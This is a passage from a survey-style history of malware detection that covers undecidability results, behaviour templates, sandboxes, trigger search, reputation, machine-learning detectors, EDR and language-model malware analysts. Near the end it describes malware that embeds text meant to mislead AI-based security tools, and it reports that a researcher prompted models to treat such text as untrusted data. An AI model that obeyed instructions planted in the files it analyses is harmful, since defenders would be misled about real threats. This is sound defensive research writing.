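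Bueno and colleagues imagined an antivirus product that would take a minute or two to guarantee that a program would not unpack or evolve into a known virus for the next six months. Six months is about 130,000 times as long as two minutes, so the product would not have time to run the program for that period on even one input. It would have to reason about many steps and inputs at once. They admitted that this seemed far from reality, and expected a slow but exact method to be useful sooner, because researchers could use its correct answers to test faster, less reliable methods.

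### Defining good-enough detection

The proofs by Chess and White, Spinellis, and Borello and Mé all assume that a detector must make no errors on any possible program. In each case, a scanner can avoid the difficulty by also flagging some broken or closely related programs. Limiting a virus's length or the ways it can change makes detection decidable, but doesn't make perfect detection easy. Selçuk and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they suggested that accurate detectors should be possible to build if time or memory is assumed to be limited.

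Chess and White described what acceptable detection would require. A scanner should find every copy of a virus that can spread, and preferably some minor variants. It should falsely flag only a vanishingly small number of the programs that are actually on people's computers. They pointed out that every widely used scanner would raise false alarms on an enormous number of harmless files that nobody has ever created, and that nobody worries about this. They called on theorists to formally define this everyday idea of detection.

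Such a definition would be difficult to write because it would have to specify which programs count, and both legitimate software and viruses keep changing. An error rate measured on last year's programs might not hold for this year's.

Spinellis also asked how to define sufficiently good detection formally, and hoped that information theory might provide an answer. He wondered whether viruses might eventually change so much that scanners would have to either flag many legitimate files or miss real infections. The more a virus changes, the shorter the fixed patterns a scanner can look for, and short patterns turn up by chance in harmless files. He thought the only reasonable long-term course was to strengthen computers' defences and develop software and working practices that slow the spread of malware.

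## 2003–2012: Behaviour templates and sandboxes

Spinellis had asked for a formal definition of good-enough detection. Over the following decade, several research teams took a more practical approach. Each proved that the exact problem it wanted to solve was undecidable, then built a tool for a weaker version.

In 2003, Christodorescu and Jha's *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* showed that very simple changes to malicious code could defeat three commercial virus scanners. The paper described detection as a game in which virus writers disguise code and researchers try to see through the disguise. Since a program's appearance was so easy to change, a detector might do better to look for what the code does.

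### Templates of malicious behaviour

In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and three colleagues published a detector that compared programs with templates. A template describes a behaviour and leaves out the details that a virus writer can easily change. One of theirs described a program that decrypts itself, roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    read a value from memory area A
    change it
    write the result to memory area B
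then jump to an address in area B
```

A and B can be any two areas, and the change can be any calculation. Suppose one copy of a worm subtracts 5 from each byte, while another combines each byte with a key and has useless instructions scattered through the loop. The two loops may have no signature in common, but both match the template.

To confirm a match, the detector must establish that the program jumps into the area it has just filled. Selçuk and colleagues report that the team used a reduction from the halting problem to prove that no program can match templates correctly in every case.

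The team's detector therefore gave only two answers, "yes" and "don't know". It disassembled the program, mapped the possible paths through each function, translated the instructions into a simpler, processor-independent form, and searched the result for each template. "Don't know" could mean that the program was harmless or that the detector had failed to analyse it. An antivirus product would have to let programs that got this answer run, because nearly all harmless software would be among them, and any worm that got it would be a false negative.

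The team tested the detector on 21 variants of three email worms, using templates for decryption and for sending mass email:

| Worm | Variants tested | Variants found |
|---|---|---|
| Netsky | 7 | 7 |
| Bagle | 7 | 7 |
| Sober | 7 | 0 |

The prototype failed on Sober because it could not match calls to Microsoft's Visual Basic library. This was unrelated to undecidability, and more programming could presumably have fixed it. For the other two worms, templates for two general behaviours detected 14 variants without a signature for any of them, which is encouraging. But three families of email worm are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the templates by hand for behaviour they already knew such worms had.

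Selçuk and colleagues also report that the detector classed 97.78% of harmless programs as benign and could not disassemble the other 2.22%, so it raised no false alarms. In the 2005 paper, these percentages apply to one group of files of similar size, but Selçuk and colleagues present them as the result for the whole sample. A legitimate program that unpacks itself in memory could still match the decryption template, because the template describes a technique and not a purpose.

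### The limits of static analysis

The template detector used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked how hard such detectors would be to evade. They wrote a tool that rewrites a finished program so that it does the same work but computes many of the values an analyser relies on in ways that are hard to work out in advance. In the strongest version, finding one of these values exactly meant solving a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

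Moser and colleagues tried the rewriting on two variants of the MyDoom worm and one of Klez. One detector they tested looked for programs that get the name of their own file from Windows and then copy that file somewhere else. It recognised all three original worms and none of the rewritten ones. Four commercial scanners also recognised all three originals, but two of them missed every rewritten worm and the other two missed one each. Moser and colleagues did not run the 2005 template detector, but they argued that it would fail for similar reasons, because it too must identify which area of memory a program writes to.

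The rewriting had few drawbacks for the attacker. The tool processed 774 Linux programs, and only 11 of them crashed afterwards. Their code grew by 237% on average with the simpler method, and processor-intensive programs took about 50% longer to run. Moser and colleagues remarked that slower code matters less to an attacker, whose program runs on other people's computers.

Moser and colleagues had not yet seen malware use these techniques to disguise its code. If it did, a scanner could treat the disguise itself as suspicious, but this would cause false alarms because some legitimate companies disguise their code to protect it from competitors. The researchers preferred to run the program. The processor eventually has to execute even a well-hidden instruction, and a monitor can then record what it does. They concluded that static analysis needed to be complemented by monitoring programs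 as they run.

### How a sandbox works

Scanners already ran programs for a limited number of steps in an emulator. A sandbox takes the idea further by giving the suspect program a complete operating system and recording its actions in detail. Antivirus companies mainly used sandboxes in their own laboratories, where a program could run for much longer than a customer would wait for a scan. An analysis usually goes like this:

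1. **Isolate.** The operator sets up a computer on which damage does not matter, often a virtual machine (a simulated PC that runs as a program on a real one), and saves a copy of its clean state.
2. **Run.** The system copies the suspect program onto this computer, starts it and lets it run for a fixed time.
3. **Record.** Monitoring software logs the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, along with the files and settings it changes, the other programs it starts and its network traffic.
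4. **Score.** The system compares the log with known malicious behaviour and adds up the evidence, much as a heuristic scanner does.
5. **Report.** The system writes a summary for an analyst or for another program, and restores the clean state for the next sample.

A program presented as an invoice viewer might copy itself to a system folder, set itself to start with the PC, and contact forty mail servers within ten seconds. An installer may do the first two and a mail program the third, but few legitimate invoice viewers would do all three. An analyst can also use the log of these actions to find which files and settings to repair.

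*Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (Willems, Holz and Freiling, 2007) describes CWSandbox, one of the early systems, which was built for 32-bit Windows and was meant to analyse malware automatically, effectively and correctly. CWSandbox later became part of a larger platform at the University of Mannheim, described in *The InMAS Approach* (Engelberth, Freiling and colleagues). The platform collected malware with honeypots (computers set up to attract attacks), analysed it mainly by running it, and displayed the results on a website.

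Speed mattered because of the number of samples. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) reported that vendors commonly received thousands of new samples a day but still created most signatures by hand. Vendors needed to separate new threats from variants of known malware before a human expert examined the samples.

*Insights gained from constructing a large scale dynamic analysis platform* (2019) cites a test of sandbox speed from 2011, in which Kirat and colleagues ran 100 samples for 15 seconds each in three environments:

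| Environment | Samples per minute | Seconds per sample | Samples per day at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU (emulator) | 3.74 | 16 | 5,400 |
| BareBox (real hardware) | 2.69 | 22 | 3,900 |
| VirtualBox (virtual machine) | 2.57 | 23 | 3,700 |

The time beyond 15 seconds went to preparing and restoring the computer. QEMU needed the least time for this, although a program gets less done in 15 seconds on an emulator than on a real processor. The makers of one commercial sandbox claimed a rate of 12,000 samples a day.

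Even this would not have been enough for a large vendor. The antivirus company Avira says in *Cuckoo Sandbox vs Reality* that it received several hundred thousand suspect files a day, far too many to examine by hand. A sandbox that processed 12,000 a day would get through only a few per cent of them. Avira also had other tools. A vendor with this many files has to run many sandboxes at once or use methods that need less computation to decide which files are worth running.

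### What a test run can prove

If a sandbox records a program infecting another file, the program is a virus, even if it infects nothing in later runs. A 15-second run with no recorded infection does not rule out a virus, because the program might still infect files later, on a different computer, or with different inputs.

The halting problem has the same asymmetry. For malware in general, even a positive result may need interpretation, because a log can show that a program deleted a thousand files but not whether the user wanted it to.

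Repeating a clean test helps only if the new run could turn out differently. If a program misbehaves at random in one run out of ten, the chance of 22 clean runs in a row is about 10%, so 22 clean runs are fairly good evidence that it doesn't misbehave in this way. But if the program misbehaves only on Friday the 13th, a tester learns no more from 22 runs on a Tuesday afternoon than from one.

Malware often depended on such conditions. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) mentions viruses that attacked on particular dates, keyloggers that recorded typing only when the window title contained certain words, and programs that joined an attack on a website only after receiving a command over the network. An analyst who ran one of these programs in a virtual machine might not see the hidden behaviour. He would then study the code,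 guess what to change and run the program again, until he found the behaviour or ran out of time or patience.

*Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*, by Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, presented Reanimator, a system for finding malicious functions that samples had not shown in a sandbox. When one sample did something malicious there, Reanimator located the code responsible and searched for similar code in other samples. The team's collections included 10,238 bots (programs that receive commands over a network) and 4,523 more that were packed. Zanero, a member of the team, reported that the system found a lot of functionality that the sandbox runs had not revealed. The method still requires at least one sample to show the malicious behaviour during a recorded run.

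Malware can also download new instructions after it has been tested, so even a complete analysis of one version may not hold for the next. A related project, Beagle, let malware download its updates, ran each new version in a monitored environment and identified the code changes that accounted for any change in behaviour.

### PolyUnpack: code that appears at run time

Packing was very common in malware, and it was a particular obstacle to static analysis because it leaves the analyser with scrambled data instead of instructions. *WaveAtlas* (2015) cites a 2010 doctoral thesis by Daniel Reynaud, who ran 100,000 malware samples and found that over 95% were packed, though it warns of an important bias in his sample. It also cites an estimate that custom packers accounted for more than 40% of cases in 2010. Tools that recognise packers by their signatures tend to miss custom ones.

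In 2006, Royal, Halpin and colleagues presented *PolyUnpack*, a method that needed no knowledge of the packer. They first proved that detecting unpacking is undecidable, then limited the number of instructions the suspect program could execute.

PolyUnpack first disassembles the program file and lists every sequence of instructions in it. It then runs the program one instruction at a time, disassembling the code that is about to run at each step and checking whether that sequence is in the list. Suppose the file contains the instruction sequences P Q R and S T, followed by a block of data. As long as the program executes Q R or S T, PolyUnpack lets it continue. If the program turns the data into instructions X Y Z and starts to execute them, PolyUnpack does not find that sequence in the list. The code must have appeared after the program started, so PolyUnpack saves it for further analysis.

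PolyUnpack compares the instructions a program runs with an initial disassembly of that same program, so an unfamiliar packer is no harder to catch than a familiar one. Selçuk and colleagues report that PolyUnpack identified many samples that PEiD, a popular signature-based tool, had missed in the same malware collection. A program that has not unpacked anything when it reaches the limit may still do so later. Also, if the initial disassembly missed some instructions, PolyUnpack would mistake them for new ones.

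A compressed game would also trigger PolyUnpack. The tool's main use is to recover the hidden code, which a scanner or an analyst can then examine like any other program.

### MineSweeper: searching for triggers

Packed code usually reveals itself soon after the program starts. Trigger-based behaviour may not appear for months. Brumley and colleagues illustrate it with a worm modelled on MyDoom, which checks the clock once and attacks a website only if the time is 10:06 on 9 November:

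```
read the clock
if day = 9 then
    if hour = 10 then
        if month = 11 then
            if minute = 6 then
                attack the website
```

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a sandbox that ran this program at a random time would have about one chance in half a million of recording an attack set for a single minute. Finding every trigger in every program is undecidable, because an attack could depend on whether an arbitrary calculation finishes. Brumley and colleagues therefore built MineSweeper to search as many paths through a program as it could in a reasonable time.

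The analyst begins by choosing which kinds of input might be triggers, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. MineSweeper then runs the program in an emulator. When the worm reads the clock, MineSweeper supplies unknowns in place of a real date and time, as in algebra. At the first test, it notes that one route requires day = 9 and the other requires any other day. It passes both conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, and then follows each route that the solver finds to be possible. The route to the attack collects one condition at each test:

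day = 9 and hour = 10 and month = 11 and minute = 6

The solver returns these four values. MineSweeper starts the original worm again, gives it a false clock reading of 10:06 on 9 November, and records the attack. The program has only five routes, one for failing each test and one for passing all four, so MineSweeper doesn't have to try half a million possible clock readings.

This technique is called symbolic execution. It is slow, so MineSweeper uses it only for instructions that depend on the chosen inputs and runs the rest normally. In the team's experiments, very few instructions depended on those inputs.

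The solver can also find that no values satisfy a condition. If one test requires the month to be 11 and a later test on the same reading requires it to be 12, the program can never pass both. MineSweeper has then ruled out that path for every possible input, which no number of clean sandbox runs could do.

Larger programs can have too many routes to explore. Twenty independent tests allow about a million combinations, and a loop can add new routes without end. MineSweeper tries tests it has not yet reached before it repeats a loop, and abandons a route if the solver takes too long. Brumley and colleagues suggested that it could sometimes run the code behind an unsolved test anyway, which would show the analyst what the code does but not whether anything could trigger it. They did not claim that MineSweeper would explore every route, and it can find only the kinds of trigger that the analyst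 has chosen.

According to Selçuk and colleagues, MineSweeper found the trigger and the hidden behaviour in every piece of malware that Brumley and colleagues tested, in 2 to 28 minutes each. Some of the samples were widespread and some were packed. Brumley and colleagues thought an analyst might have needed days. But they had chosen malware that contained triggers, so the results do not show how often MineSweeper would miss one in an unfamiliar program. At those speeds, one computer could process about 50 to 720 samples a day, compared with several thousand for an ordinary sandbox. That is fast enough for a vendor to examine a suspicious program closely, but too slow to sort through everything that arrives.

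### Malware that recognises a sandbox

A sandbox differs from an ordinary PC in small ways, partly because it has to record what programs do. Some malware checks for these differences and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Such malware resembles Cohen's contradictory virus, which infects only if the detector clears it, but it is much easier to write. Its author needs only a sign that a test is under way, not a copy of the detector or a prediction of its verdict.

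Sandbox detection makes the asymmetry of test runs worse. Clean runs on many dates and with many inputs are good evidence against an ordinary trigger. But if a program does harm only when it detects no sandbox, all of those runs may be clean for the same reason, and more runs in the same sandbox add no evidence.

Malware that evaded analysis was common enough for researchers to collect in quantity. *MalGene*, a later paper, tested a method of analysing it on 2,810 samples. All of these samples were evasive, so the number does not show how common evasion was among malware in general.

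Defenders can try to make a sandbox look more like an ordinary PC, or do without simulation. BareBox, one of the environments in the 2011 speed test, ran samples on a real computer and restored it afterwards. It processed 28% fewer samples per minute than the emulator but slightly more than the virtual machine, so defenders could avoid virtual machines without making analysis much slower. Malware may still look for other differences between a laboratory computer and a customer's.

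*MalGene* builds signatures of the evasion itself, but only after someone has noticed that a sample is evasive. It uses methods from bioinformatics to find where in the sample's system calls the evasion happens, then identifies the information that the sample checked. The resulting signature helps analysts understand the trick quickly and group samples that use the same one.

Evasion also has drawbacks for the attacker. Malware that stays inactive in every virtual machine does no harm to customers who work in one, and scanners can look for the code that checks for a sandbox. MineSweeper can treat the result of such a check as an unknown input if the analyst includes it among the possible triggers.

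## 2007–2026: Reputation, machine learning and response after infection

By 2007 new malware was arriving too fast for anyone to study every specimen, even with tools like MineSweeper. *Malware vs. anti-malware* (Marx, 2008) reported that the German testing institute AV-TEST had received about 333,000 different malware files in 2005, 972,000 in 2006 and 5,490,000 in 2007, or about one every six seconds. A commercial malware industry had replaced the hobbyists, and its programs seldom copied themselves. *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) reported that viruses and worms had almost died out and that Trojan horses had taken their place. Cohen's theorem does not cover Trojan horses, but Rice's theorem does, because it applies to anything a program might do.

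AV-TEST's *Security Report 2017/2018* (2018) gives later yearly totals, with a slightly revised figure for 2007:

| Year | New malware files, in millions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.9 | 16,000 |
| 2010 | 17.6 | 48,000 |
| 2013 | 83.2 | 228,000 |
| 2015 | 144.0 | 395,000 |
| 2017 | 121.7 | 333,000 |

In March 2026 AV-TEST's *Malware* page put the number of new samples at over 450,000 a day, or about 164 million a year. This figure is only a rough guide to 2026, because it includes "potentially unwanted" programs and AV-TEST had already published it in April 2022. B2B Cyber Security's *Windows* report from early 2023 cited 7 to 10 million new Windows samples a month, or 84 to 120 million a year. The steep growth therefore seems to have ended around 2014.

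These are counts of files, so two files that differ in a single byte count as two. The totals also depend on how the files are counted. AV-TEST's *Useful and useless statistics about viruses and anti-virus programs* (2010) put the total for 2005 at nearly 130,000, well under half of Marx's figure. The number of distinct malicious programs is far smaller than the number of files. In a collection of 1.6 million malicious files from 2023 and 2024, which excluded near-duplicates from the same week, 12 families accounted for 34% of the files.

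Vendors first responded with more signatures. In 2007, the 45 products that AV-TEST monitored issued 148,869 updates, about nine a day each. These updates totaled 1.6 terabytes, three times as much as in 2005. Marx expected longer scans, more memory use and more false positives if this growth continued. Morgenstern and Marx (2007), in *Testing of "Dynamic Detection"*, pointed out that customers still had to wait for each new signature.

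### Judging a file by its reputation

Marx suggested that vendors could keep an online database of all known good and bad programs and check every new file against it. He thought the database would need billions of entries and that some users would worry about privacy. Cloud reputation services are a version of this idea. The antivirus product computes a file's cryptographic checksum and sends the checksum to the vendor's server. If the file is already known to be good or bad, the server can return that verdict at once. If not, it can use any recorded history of the file, such as when a customer first encountered it, how many computers have it and where they got it.

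An invented example shows how this works:

| File | First seen | Computers that have it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a popular browser | Two days ago | 30 million | The maker's website |
| Freshly mutated Trojan horse | Four minutes ago | 1 | A website registered last week |
| A small firm's new payroll program | Four minutes ago | 1 | The firm's website |

Mutating a Trojan horse hides it from signatures, but it also gives the file a new checksum and therefore no history. If an attacker sends the same file to 10,000 people, antivirus software may block every copy once one is identified. If the attacker sends each person a different file, each file is found nowhere else. This is rare for popular legitimate programs, because millions of people install identical copies.

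The payroll program does fit this description, and a product that blocked every rare file would also block small firms' software and the new files that programmers create all day. Vendors therefore usually treat rarity as a reason for a warning or a closer look, and combine it with other evidence.

A reputation service looks up a file's checksum and counts the computers that have the file. Both tasks are decidable because neither requires working out what a program will do. Keeping the data on a server also makes testing riskier for the attacker. He can test a new file privately against a scanner on his own computer, but every query to a reputation service may reveal the file to the vendor.

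### Restricting what can run

A computer with an allowlist runs only programs that somebody has approved, rather than blocking those it recognises as harmful. It can identify approved programs by checksum. A new virus can't run, whatever it does, because it isn't on the list, but a new version of a word processor can't run either until somebody approves it. Allowlists work well on a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, but less well on a programmer's computer.

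An allowlist lets people share any information but restricts what can run, a compromise between Cohen's two options of isolation and sharing. A strict allowlist must also control scripts, because an allowed program such as PowerShell on Windows can run a malicious script that reached the computer as data, much as a word processor can run a macro virus.

Code signing spares administrators from approving every file separately. The developer computes a checksum of the program and signs it with a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised company links the key to the developer's name. The user's computer can then confirm that the program has not changed since the developer signed it. Signing also helps with the payroll program's problem, because a new release can inherit its developer's reputation.

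However, a signature identifies a program's signer and doesn't show that the program is harmless. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes Recipe Lister, an installer that claimed to be a recipe-finding application but ran a malicious script that gave attackers access to the computer. The installer's certificate named Global Tech Allies Ltd., and the installer appeared in more than 50 organisations. The signature at first made the file look legitimate to static detection. Palo Alto's product then flagged it as suspicious because few computers in the customer's organisation had software from this signer and because the file's contents looked almost perfectly random, a sign of compression or encryption. A test run in Palo Alto's cloud sandbox confirmed that the file was malicious. The issuer has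 since revoked the certificate, but an issuer can do this only after someone notices the abuse.

App stores combine signing with review. Staff and software examine each app before the store offers it, and the store can withdraw it later. Review is a form of detection and has the same limits, so phones also restrict what an installed app can do. Each app has its own storage, cannot change other apps' code, and needs permission to use things like the camera or contacts. Under these rules, a virus in Cohen's sense has very little room to spread between apps, though people can still share photographs and messages.

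A Trojan horse only needs the user to install it and grant the permissions it requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses the accessibility interface to read the screen and imitate taps. Software for disabled users needs the same powers, so Android cannot simply remove them. Google reported in May 2026 that its current detection had found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its store, though this does not rule out a version that the detection missed.

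### Detectors that learn from examples

IBM's boot-sector network learned its weights from a few hundred examples. Machine-learning detectors of the 2020s also learn from examples, but use millions. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, along with detectors trained on them, so that researchers can compare their detectors on the same files. The files include Windows, Linux and Android programs and PDF documents.

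The detector works from a list of 2,568 numbers, called features, that software computes from each file. They include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the contents look, which of 76 suspicious or informative text patterns appear, and details of any digital signature. Another 88 features record errors and warnings from the software that reads the file's structure, because packed malware often breaks the rules of the file format.

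The training procedure then builds 500 decision trees, one after another. Each tree is a series of tests on the file's features, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size, and the results raise or lower the file's score. The procedure builds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

Training also requires a label for every file, and nobody could analyse three million files by hand. Joyce and colleagues used the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many products at once. They waited at least 30 days after a file first appeared there, to give vendors time to update their products. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the files in between, which removed many of the doubtful cases that a real product has to classify. A malicious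 file that every product still missed after the wait was labelled harmless, so a detector trained on these labels may learn the products' mistakes.

Someone also has to choose the score above which a file counts as malicious. When the threshold was set so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of malicious ones. In a test with 303,000 files of each kind, it would have missed about 16,700 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues noted that many uses require a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Meeting that requirement takes a higher threshold, which catches less malware.

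### How accuracy declines

A detector learns from old malware and then has to identify new malware. To imitate this, Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on files from the 52 weeks up to 21 September 2024 and tested it on files that first appeared in the following 12 weeks. If they had split the data at random, the training set would have included malware from the same weeks as the test set.

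Joyce and colleagues found little sign of decline over those 12 weeks. The detector scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.7% of the time (the paper gives 99.5% in one place). But most of the new malware was variants of families in the training data. The test also included 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from that data, and they concluded that the detector was clearly worse at finding these.

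Their evidence for this was a drop in precision, the share of flagged files that are really malicious. Averaged over all possible detection rates, precision was 0.997 in the ordinary test and 0.899 for the new families. Part of this drop came from the larger share of harmless files in the second test, which had 112 for each malicious file, while the first had equal numbers. More harmless files mean more false alarms and therefore lower precision, even if the detector recognises malware just as well.

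Stronger evidence comes from 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. The detector ranked one of these above a random harmless file only 95.4% of the time, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. The mix of malicious and harmless files in the test does not affect this measure, so it cannot explain the decline. Joyce and colleagues chose these files because existing detectors had missed them, so they were bound to be difficult. The files also came from the whole 64-week period, so the result shows the effect of evasion rather than age.

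Vendors can retrain their detectors on new malware, but they first need reliable labels for it. A detector trained on labels like EMBER2024's would always lag at least a month behind.

### Recording attacks that get through

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. A monitoring program on each computer records which programs start, what started them, which files and settings they change, and which other computers they contact. It sends these records to a central server, where rules, machine-learning detectors and human analysts search them for signs of an attack.

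Suppose an employee opens an invoice and nothing seems wrong. The EDR records show that the document started a script, the script contacted an unfamiliar server, and a new program set itself to run whenever the computer starts. Together, these actions are suspicious enough to raise an alarm, as they would be in a sandbox log. An analyst can disconnect the computer from the network, stop the program and use the records to find what it changed.

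The records are useful even if nobody notices the attack at the time. When a vendor learns a month later that the server belonged to attackers, it can search the records for every computer that contacted the server. Cohen's administrators had banned a plan for logging, much like EDR's, that could have traced a virus.

Malware can evade a sandbox by waiting for a particular date or for a real victim's computer, but under EDR the monitor will still be running when that condition is eventually met. By then, however, the harm may have begun. An analyst can delete a program and restore changed settings, but cannot make a document secret again once an attacker has copied it. Seven of the samples in Unit 42's study belonged to FunkSec, ransomware that tried to disable Windows's built-in antivirus software and delete the snapshots Windows uses to restore files. Undoing such an attack may require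 backups that the malware cannot reach.

Some intrusions leave no malicious file to scan. Attackers may log in with stolen passwords and use the programs already on the computer. CrowdStrike reported that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to a vendor's blog (Swif, 2026). CrowdStrike sells EDR, and the figure covers only what its products detected, but it helps explain why companies record activity as well as scanning files.

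### Project Ire and other AI analysts

Scanners and EDR still leave some programs that only an expert can judge. On 5 August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype that uses a language model to judge them. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains how the prototype analyses a program without information about where it came from.

Ordinary tools first identify the file type and map the possible paths through the program's code. The language model then examines the program function by function. It can call a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code, or a sandbox, and it adds each finding to a log of evidence. A separate tool checks the claims in the model's report against the log and against statements from human experts. The system then classifies the program as malicious or harmless. In one case, the model interpreted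 a piece of code as a defence against analysis, and the checking tool marked the claim as unsupported. The system still correctly identified the program as malware designed to shut down antivirus software.

Microsoft published results from two tests. Recall is the share of malicious files that the system found:

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
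| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is closer to the work that experts do. It used files that none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify, all newer than the language model's training data. The published rates imply that about 55% of the files were malicious. On that basis, Project Ire found nearly 600 malicious files, missed about 1,600 and raised about 70 false alarms. The detections were useful because the other systems could not classify those files, but a verdict of "harmless" was weak evidence that a file was safe.

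These are Microsoft's own results, which it called preliminary. It also pointed out that malware classification has no "computable validator", meaning that no program can confirm that a verdict is right. A researcher can prove that a bug crashes a program by crashing it, but only an expert can judge whether suspicious behaviour is malicious. Even experts make mistakes. Mike Walker of Microsoft told Help Net Security that Project Ire had sometimes contradicted a human expert and been right.

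In 2026 Microsoft gave Project Ire a variant of LOTUSLITE, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a PC. On 28 May, only one of 72 products on VirusTotal had flagged the file, and a week later seven of 70 did. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports that Project Ire called the file malicious after a single run and described its behaviour in detail. One function's name suggested that it intercepted network traffic, but Project Ire noted that the code did not show this. The result is impressive, but it is a single case, and Microsoft had found the file by searching for programs that behaved like LOTUSLITE. In August 2026 Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still described the system's release within Microsoft's antivirus product as yet to come.

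Other companies had released AI analysts by then. Google Threat Intelligence announced one in February 2026 in *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports*, and CrowdStrike has made its Malware Analysis Agent generally available. Google Cloud's *Automated malware triage and analysis with Google agentic threat intelligence* says its agent can give a nearly instant verdict on an unknown file, but that a human may still need to take some files apart.

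*MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared six language models on the same 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The models received information extracted from each program without running it, such as text and the names of system functions. When asked for a direct verdict, they correctly classified 85.9% to 96.2% of the files. Choi also had them list suspicious features, which a fixed formula weighted and added up, much like a heuristic scanner of the 1990s. This method was less accurate for all six models, at 70.7% to 88.0%, but it allowed Choi to inspect the calculation and change the formula without querying the models again.

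The models had very different false alarm rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 99.3% of the malicious Windows programs but flagged 18.5% of the harmless programs, while Qwen3.5-397B caught 96.7% and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless ones.

Choi's most important result may be a warning about such tests. A simple classifier that knew only a program's processor type, its size, how random it looked, and whether it was packed or signed averaged 93.6% on the malicious and harmless Windows programs. The language models' direct verdicts averaged 92.4%. The simple classifier had the advantage of training on this collection, in which most 32-bit Windows programs were malicious and most 64-bit ones harmless. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model understood what the programs do. (EMBER2024 avoids this particular shortcut by including equal numbers of malicious and harmless files of each type.)

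An AI that analyzes malware can also write a convincing report that is wrong. An analyst at the antivirus company G DATA (2026) had seen people post AI-generated malware reports full of errors and receive praise for them. Some researchers admitted to using a model's explanation of disguised code as fact even though they knew the model had probably made parts of it up. But the analyst decided to test the tools thoroughly after an AI outperformed him at his own work.

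### Malware that uses language models

Malware authors also use language models, sometimes while the malware is running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five examples in November 2025:

| Malware | Connection with language models | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks a model to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts that search for, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |
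| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents and system information | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in attacks |

Google's analysts first saw malware query a language model during a real attack when a Russian government-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. FRUITSHELL attacks the models that defenders use to analyze malware. Such a model has to read the text inside a suspicious program, and that text may contain instructions aimed at the model. Choi therefore prompted the models to treat this text as untrusted data.

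PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the metamorphic viruses of the 1990s. One version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire source code every hour. Scanner makers could detect older metamorphic viruses by studying the limited set of changes that each one made, but a language model can rewrite code in far more ways. But each new version of PROMPTFLUX had to keep the Gemini access key and the instructions for rewriting itself, which gave defenders something constant to look for. It also had to contact Google, which disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Google found that parts of the program were unfinished and that it could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

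By May 2026 Google had found more examples, including CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless filler code written by a language model to hide their purpose. LONGSTREAM's filler checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. In 1987 Cohen had already described a virus that inserts useless statements, but a language model can produce filler that looks like part of an ordinary program. Another program, PROMPTSPY, sends a description of the phone's screen to a model, which returns the taps and swipes to perform. Its operators can replace its access keys remotely, so disabling one key may not stop it for long.

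To measure how common such malware was, Unit 42 collected 405 samples with a connection to AI, including programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their names. It found only 12 of them in the records from its customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as bait. Unit 42 reported that its existing methods had caught all 12, and concluded that AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran.

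This is reassuring about early AI-related malware, but less so about malware in 2026. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its customer records ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX. The study also searched for 405 exact files, so it would have missed malware that rewrote itself for each victim, because every copy would have been a different file.

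## What tests of antivirus products show, up to 2026

Unit 42 was judging its own company's products when it reported that they caught all 12 samples. Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and the Austrian institute AV-Comparatives test many vendors' products against the same malware and publish the results, so customers can compare them.

### How the laboratories test

Some tests use stored files, as if malware had arrived on a USB stick or a network drive. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), each product first scanned the files with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran every file the scans missed, so that the product could still stop it by its behaviour. A product failed on a sample if it did not prevent or reverse all the malware's changes within a set time.

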